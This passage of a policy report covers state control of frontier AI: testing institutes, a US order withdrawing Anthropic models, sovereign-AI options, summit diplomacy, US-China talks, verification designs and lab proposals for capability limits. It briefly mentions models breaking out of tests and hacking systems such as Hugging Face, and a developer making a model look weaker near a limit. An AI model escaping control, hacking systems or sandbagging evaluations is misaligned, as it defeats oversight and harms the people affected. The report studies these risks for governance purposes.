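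The lawyers' argument is stronger for unreleased models, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Developers' newest and most capable models remain unreleased for weeks or months. A court may have to settle the question if the Commission fines a developer over such a test.

### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) still depends on developers' consent to test closed models. It studies hacking, chemical and biological misuse, the strength of safeguards, and models that act outside human control. Its 2026 publications include the test of Mythos Preview and the report on AISI's own faulty tests.

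In July AISI and its American counterpart assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives the results on a simulated 32-step attack, which can be set beside AISI's earlier results:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview (spring) | 22 | 3 in 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Leading American models (July) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

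Kimi K3 performed slightly better than Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, but it was much further behind the best closed models at writing exploits. On 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

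The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. Ministers delayed the bill in 2025, reportedly to avoid diverging from the Trump administration and to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By December 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was prioritising a proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

There is a reasonable case for relying on consent. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI published its test of Mythos Preview in the spring, while the EU spent months seeking access before Anthropic agreed in June, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU did not yet have its enforcement powers, so this comparison shows the value of AISI's skill and relationships more than any weakness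 in the AI Act.

Relying on developers' consent works less well when a test goes badly for them. AISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but it can't make the company fix the model or keep it off the British market. Parliament could give that power to a separate regulator and leave AISI as a technical adviser, but developers might then be less candid with AISI because its findings could lead to an order from the regulator.

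### What the shutdown meant abroad

The June order made no exception for allies. Companies that used Fable 5 through a large cloud provider also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of who sold the service. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Approved American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

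The order probably did little direct damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few foreign users could have depended on it yet, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. The precedent is more serious, because Commerce could send the same letter about a model that a country's banks and hospitals had used for a year.

Many programmes that governments now describe as protection against a shutdown began earlier. In 2025 the EU launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion and would pay for four or five data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's AI company, already has about 550,000 chips. The European Commission has since announced a technological sovereignty package that includes a strategy for open-source software and a proposed law to expand European cloud and AI infrastructure.

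In Britain, partners including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", but the country seems to lack the resources to build a frontier model. A British consortium is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power.

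Other countries have more modest aims. Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Sarvam in India concentrate on languages and uses that large developers neglect. Many governments also build on Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards Chinese models. That is plausible, but they were already popular before June, so their popularity is weak evidence that the shutdown influenced anyone's choice.

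### Is sovereign AI a necessity?

*Sovereign by necessity?*, by two researchers at the University of Surrey, makes the fullest case for treating access to frontier models as a security problem. It argues that defenders increasingly need these models because attackers have them, that the United States has shown it can cut off access, and that almost no country can train its own. It recommends guaranteed access, locally hosted models, shared regional computing, skilled staff and ordinary cybersecurity.

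The claim that defenders need frontier models is only partly convincing. According to the article itself, most successful break-ins exploit basic failings, and much defensive work does not need the best models. But the exploit test shows that Kimi K3 would be much less useful than a leading closed model for one defensive task, working out whether an attacker could turn a newly found flaw into full control of a system.

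The article argues that the June controls are unlikely to be an aberration, even though Commerce lifted them within 18 days, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The limits on GPT-5.6's launch and Commerce's later warnings to developers support this argument.

On training, the article draws on research which finds that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model costs C to train today, matching it t months later costs roughly

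C × 2^(−t/8)

before any savings from better chips. For a $1 billion model, this comes to about $350 million after one year, $125 million after two and $44 million after three. A determined country can therefore build an old frontier model quite cheaply. But the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Even if that growth slows, as the article thinks it may, a country that spends the same amount every year will fall further behind.

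*The End of the Foundation Model Era* takes the opposite view of costs, citing DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its R1 model in 2025 for under $6 million. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a new national programme because it leaves out the earlier research, the chips and the years it took to build the team.

The article compares frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison explains the political motive well but is less helpful on cost, because a navigation satellite remains useful for a decade or more, while a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

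### Train, host, contract or bargain

A country without a leading developer has four main ways to reduce its dependence. The costs come from *Sovereign by necessity?*, except those in the last two rows.

| Option | Rough cost | What it secures | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a model | Over $1 billion for one frontier run by 2027 | A model no foreign government can withdraw | Foreign chips, and a growing gap with the leaders |
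| Host open weights | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A working fallback if a foreign service stops | Future versions, foreign chips and removable safeguards |
| Contract for access | The price of the service, plus any guarantees | The best models, perhaps with notice and compensation | An order from the supplier's own government |
| Bargain with allies | Political concessions | Advance consultation and exemptions | A change of policy or government |

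Training a national model makes most sense where the market neglects a language or a public service. Adapting an open-weight model for that purpose costs only a few million dollars, but does little to end dependence on other countries for hardware. About 70% of the national AI projects in an index cited by the article have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

Hosting open weights is the best protection against a sudden shutdown, as long as the country stores the weights before it needs them and has machines ready to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The country would keep its copy but might not get the next version, because China's draft export rules would give officials a chance to stop a future release. In July the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models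 too, which prompted a protest letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies. If a country relies on American cloud services, the US government could control its access to both its usual model and its open-weight fallback.

Contracts help more with ordinary commercial problems than with government orders. A supplier can promise notice, but it can't keep that promise if its government gives it 90 minutes to comply. In 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. This commitment is useful, but customers might still lose access during the case. Using two suppliers in different countries gives better protection. A June memorandum gave US national-security agencies similar instructions, telling them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

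Bargaining is the only option that could preserve access to the best closed models when Washington wants to restrict them. The United Arab Emirates obtained a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Europe has more to bargain with, including a large market and ASML, the Dutch company that is the world's leading maker of the machines used to produce advanced chips. But withholding those machines would take months or years to slow American AI, while Anthropic's models went offline in one evening. A European government with a tested fallback could keep essential services running during a dispute and would be under less pressure to accept Washington's terms.

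## What state control does to international coordination

A government that negotiates access to American models reduces its dependence, but it remains exposed to how other countries use their models. An attacker can use a model from one country against a hospital in another, so each government's security depends partly on rules that other governments set. Between 2023 and 2026, governments produced summit declarations, a network of testers, a UN panel and a plan for an alert channel between the United States and China, but no agreement that lets one country check what another country's developers are building.

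### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to keep meeting. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the most specific promises, committing to write safety frameworks. A group of governments that did not include China said it would work on shared thresholds for severe risk and hoped to bring proposals to the next summit.

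When that summit met in Paris in February 2025, its subject had changed from safety to "action". The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that many attendees thought the summit was less a forum for managing AI than a trade show promoting it. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India, which hosted the Delhi summit in February 2026, focused on AI's impact and on sharing its benefits among nations.

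There was a good reason to widen the agenda. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the seven G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred countries had joined none. Those hundred had little reason to attend a meeting about thresholds for models they could not build. But as the summits grew broader, the most dangerous models received less attention. Chesterman points out that human rights law also began with commitments that many countries joined but that required little of them. Strengthening those commitments took decades, whereas developers release new frontier models every few months.

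None of the four summits created a legal duty. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but the treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and members do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

### The network of institutes

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government testing institutes. Belfield lists its members in 2024 as the United States, Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China had said it would set up its own institute but did not belong to the network. Members compared methods and ran joint tests, but they could not require a developer to hand over a model or require one another to act on a bad result.

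In December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain and the United States had already renamed their own institutes. The new name describes the work fairly well, and governments with different politics can still cooperate on measurement. In July 2026, weeks after the June order cut off British users along with everyone else, the British and American institutes jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. However, this was a rival's open-weight model, which neither institute needed permission to examine.

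### The UN, the G7 and the G20

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The panel warned that AI agents' ability to do software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence.

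In the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The General Assembly has given the scientific panel a three-year term but authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in May 2027. The process gives poorer countries a voice and a common set of facts, but the states with frontier developers can ignore both.

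The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the US Commerce Department had cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch. The leaders' most detailed commitments on AI concerned child safety. They also discussed supply chains and how to share information about incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for developers, which had been updated a month earlier. Tanner and colleagues also record no agreement on when one member may cut off another's access to a model, as the US had just done.

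The G20 is a better place for a global agreement because it includes China and Russia, but its members have moved away from one. In November 2025, its leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that treated AI mainly as a means of development. The United States took no part in the declaration (Atlantic Council, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). When the United States held the presidency in 2026, a White House official said it would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

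G20 ministers adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) at Chapel Hill in September. They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies and supported voluntary cooperation. China and Russia both backed the text, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting standards. The US, China and Russia could agree on sovereignty because it leaves each of them free to do as it likes.

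### Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China matter more than any of these forums. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026.

The US and Chinese delegations at the Beijing summit in May planned a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested in the talks because the United States was ahead in AI.

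In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a direct channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). A regular dialogue was due to begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

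Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions but is much vaguer, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice would also count as "involved".

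An alert channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Suppose an American model escaped a test, as several did in 2026, and broke into a Chinese bank. A message within the hour could persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But neither government would have to send such a message or answer one. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

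The talks have also left the main disputes unresolved. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides still disagreed about AI chips and export controls. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American curbs on chips to test the improvement in relations.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had been offering the country as an "honest broker" since September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November, he proposed a Manchester Compact with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

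- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI, Britain's testing institute, was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries.

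Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail for more capable models. AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments could adopt the second and third guardrails now by passing laws that require reports and outside checks.

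Britain has not passed such a law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement first. British negotiators will therefore ask other countries to accept independent checks that developers in Britain can still refuse. They will start from the Carolina Principles, and because the G20 works by consensus, either the United States or China can block anything stronger.

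| Process | What participants promised or set up | What they remain free to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | More discussion of frontier risks | Release any model |
| Seoul, 2024 | Company safety frameworks, and work on shared thresholds | Rewrite the frameworks and agree no thresholds |
| Paris and Delhi, 2025 and 2026 | Broad statements on action, impact and shared benefits | Decline to sign, as two countries did in Paris |
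| Institutes' network | Joint work on test methods | Keep models and results to themselves |
| UN panel and dialogue | Regular evidence and a second meeting in 2027 | Ignore the evidence |
| G7 at Évian, 2026 | Measures to protect children, and talks on incidents | Cut off one another's access to models |
| US–China talks, 2026 | An alert channel and an exchange of testing practices | Stay silent about an incident |
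| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Reject the proposal |

### What only a state can do

Companies can promise restraint to one another, but only governments can make treaties and compel companies to obey them. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, states committed to bringing their digital laws into line with human rights but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect those rights, as Chesterman observes. Until 2026, a Chinese diplomat could reasonably have doubted that Washington would hold American developers to a promise it had made on their behalf. The June order removed much of that doubt, since Anthropic withdrew two models within five hours of receiving a letter.

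States are also better placed than developers to admit inspectors. If a developer showed its weights to foreign experts on its own initiative, its government might treat the disclosure as an illegal export. A government that has agreed to inspections can grant an exemption, protect the developer's secrets and demand the same access abroad.

The small number of frontier developers makes state control more useful for international coordination. Belfield notes that regulators need to watch only the five to ten largest companies. Two governments with firm authority over their own companies could cover most frontier training without waiting for 191 others.

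### When protection looks like a threat

A security dilemma arises when one country acts to protect itself, another sees this as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. The Cairo Review argues that state control of AI creates such a dilemma. American analysts see Beijing steering its developers and conclude that it has effectively nationalised them, while Chinese analysts conclude from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that no American company can keep its own rules once the military needs its model.

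Chinese officials have evidence for their interpretation. According to the Cairo Review, American intelligence reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic placed engineers inside the NSA. Tanner and colleagues add that a presidential memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A safety test run by the NSA can look like a weapons trial to Chinese officials.

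The suspicion makes ordinary safety measures harder to share. If the United States proposed that both countries keep models with strong hacking abilities off the market, China might suspect an attempt to preserve the American lead. If China asked to see how the NSA tests for those abilities, the United States might suspect spying. In June, the Cairo Review expected this deadlock and predicted that talks would produce little beyond crisis communication and a common interest in stopping non-state actors. The agreements that followed in September and November fit that prediction closely.

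Secrecy also limits what allies can check. Britain's institute can repeat a published test and report whether it gets the same result, but it cannot repeat a classified American benchmark unless Washington shares it. An ally without access has to trust the NSA's finding, run its own test or go without a result.

The June order gave allies another reason for caution. In December 2025 the United States had launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. China's rival organisation had no Western members. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing G7-led and China-led regimes could split technical standards, and that new UN bodies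 could prove ineffective.

Some of this distrust has causes other than state control. The United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, when developers still made nearly every decision about their models. Companies have also added to the distrust. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for arguing both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States must stay decisively ahead of China. A fully private industry that lobbied for export controls would also look hostile to Beijing, although outsiders could examine its tests more easily.

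### When an agreement would hold

A calculation with invented numbers shows why these suspicions matter. Two countries agree not to train models above a certain level of hacking ability. A country that keeps the agreement gets a benefit of 3. If it cheats undetected, it gets 5, because it alone has the better model. If the other country catches it, the agreement collapses, the race resumes, and the cheating country gets only 1.

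With a chance p of detection, cheating brings on average

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, that is, when p is at least one half.

Suppose the chance of detecting cheating is 30% without inspections. The average payoff from cheating is then 3.8, and the agreement fails. If both governments make their developers report large training runs and let inspectors into data centres, the chance of detection might rise to 70%. The average payoff from cheating would then fall to 2.2, and both countries would do better to comply.

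Repeated inspections can work even if each one is unlikely to find a violation. If each has a 20% chance of finding it and the chances are independent, three inspections find it 49% of the time and four find it 59% of the time. The chances are not independent if the violator hides its training in a data centre that is not on the inspectors' list, because all four inspections would then miss it.

State control can also lower the chance of detecting cheating. Private developers leak a lot of information because their staff change jobs, publish papers and talk to journalists, and customers can test their products. If a government moved frontier training to a classified site, most of those sources would disappear. At a 10% chance of detection, the payoff from cheating would be 4.6.

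State control can also change the benefits of cheating. A government that runs its own frontier project may value a secret lead more than a company would, because it can use the model for spying or war. If undetected cheating brings a payoff of 7 instead of 5, the chance of detection has to reach two-thirds to deter it.

The calculation assumes that each country believes the other is complying. A country that suspects its rival is already cheating will value its own restraint at less than 3, so a false suspicion can destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. Inspections therefore have to detect cheating and also reassure a compliant country when its rival is complying too.

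### Four designs for an agreement

*Mutual recognition of tests* would be the easiest to start. A model that passed an approved test in one allied country would not have to repeat it in another. The United States and the EU already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. Rasser's proposal for a statutory American review agency includes a path to such recognition. If the United States, Britain and the EU each asked for 30 days with a model in turn, its developer would wait 90 days, and recognition could reduce that to 30. Allies would need to see one another's methods and findings, so Rasser's agency, which would issue written decisions, would suit recognition much better than a classified threshold would. Recognition would not restrain countries outside the group.

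*An inspection agency* would cover rivals too. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would grow out of the institutes' network and the summits, help members benefit from AI, and check that national regulators were enforcing common safeguards. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has also suggested an IAEA-like body that could include China.

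The agency's inspectors would mainly check data centres. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

That limit on what inspectors see could be decisive. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Checks on chips avoid the Chinese objection. The argument about the United States is less convincing, because a domestic law cannot protect an American hospital from a model trained abroad.

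*A non-proliferation treaty for chips* would supply the penalty. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, countries that did not accept the agency's safeguards could not import the most advanced AI chips. Members would give each chip an identity number, record every transfer in a register and audit some chips at random. Later chips might have built-in features to support these checks. The plan is plausible because many steps in the chip supply chain have only 1 to 3 manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each export-controlled nuclear good.

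But the threat of losing imported chips works best against countries that cannot make their own, and China is working hard to produce its own. Better training methods also weaken the treaty. If they continue to halve the computing needed every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about an eighth of that in two years, and a developer could secretly train it in a much smaller data centre. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if such improvements, or training spread across many sites, meant that frontier models no longer needed huge data centres.

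*An allied public–private partnership* proposes that the United States, its allies and their companies train frontier models together at a few highly secure sites. Belfield suggests starting with a pilot, gradually bringing in the remaining projects and negotiating with adversaries last. Members could easily monitor one another because their own staff would work at the sites. They would still have to verify that no company or government was running a separate project.

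Belfield thinks such a partnership would be less adversarial than a purely national one. It may seem so to a Dutch or Japanese minister, but Beijing would more likely see an American-led alliance with the best models and a monopoly on training them, which is close to what it already fears.

| Design | What members must verify | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual recognition | Test methods and results | Leaves out rivals |
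| Inspection agency | Large training runs in data centres | Cannot inspect a site it does not know about |
| Chip treaty | The location and use of every advanced chip | Little hold over a country with its own chips |
| Allied partnership | That nobody trains frontier models elsewhere | Looks like containment |

All four are more ambitious than anything governments have begun to negotiate. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development. Even if their methods would work, two governments would have to agree to use them. Chatham House expects such an agreement only after a crisis, and Chesterman agrees that major changes in global institutions usually follow one. Even a crisis may not bring quick action, since the IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

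### States or companies

These designs assume that governments can carry out the agreements they sign, which Chesterman doubts. He accepts that states keep formidable powers over markets, chips and the companies themselves, but he thinks a few companies still make the most important decisions about frontier models and have no common plan with governments or one another. Chatham House adds that regulators cannot match the companies' resources. Cloud companies were expected to spend $527 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act.

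The Cairo Review takes nearly the opposite view. It says "soft nationalization" is already under way in the United States, with private owners keeping their companies while the government gains early access, a say over releases and priority in a crisis. On this account, the companies' money is not reliable evidence of who makes the final decisions.

The events of 2026 favor the Cairo Review's view on decisions about release and Chesterman's on decisions about training. Washington took two models off the market and limited the launch of a third, and Beijing can suspend any public chatbot. But no government is known to have stopped a company from training a frontier model in 2026, and the American review begins only when a model is well advanced. An agreement about which models to release could therefore rely on powers that both governments have already used. Most of the proposed treaties,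 however, need an agreement about which models to train, which would require the United States in particular to do something it has not yet tried.

### The labs' proposals for limits

In late November 2026, the companies themselves began to propose limits on development. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. In a December response, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's pause has so little effect because its competitors keep working.

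On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which indicates how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and developers everywhere could apply it to the same text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity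 misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Developers normally want their models to score well on tests, but a developer close to a capability limit would want its model to look worse than it was.

An independent body would therefore have to run the measurement, with access to the model and the authority to punish false reports. Competitors cannot easily give one another that access. In the United States, an agreement among rivals to hold back their products could also break antitrust law unless the government approved it. A developer that refused to sign would take customers from those that did.

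Governments could solve these problems within their own borders by turning the limit into law. They would still need an agreement with one another, because neither American nor Chinese developers will accept a limit for long if the other country's developers can freely exceed it. The dialogue on testing that Trump and Xi agreed to is the obvious place to discuss such an agreement, but neither president has publicly proposed a limit there.
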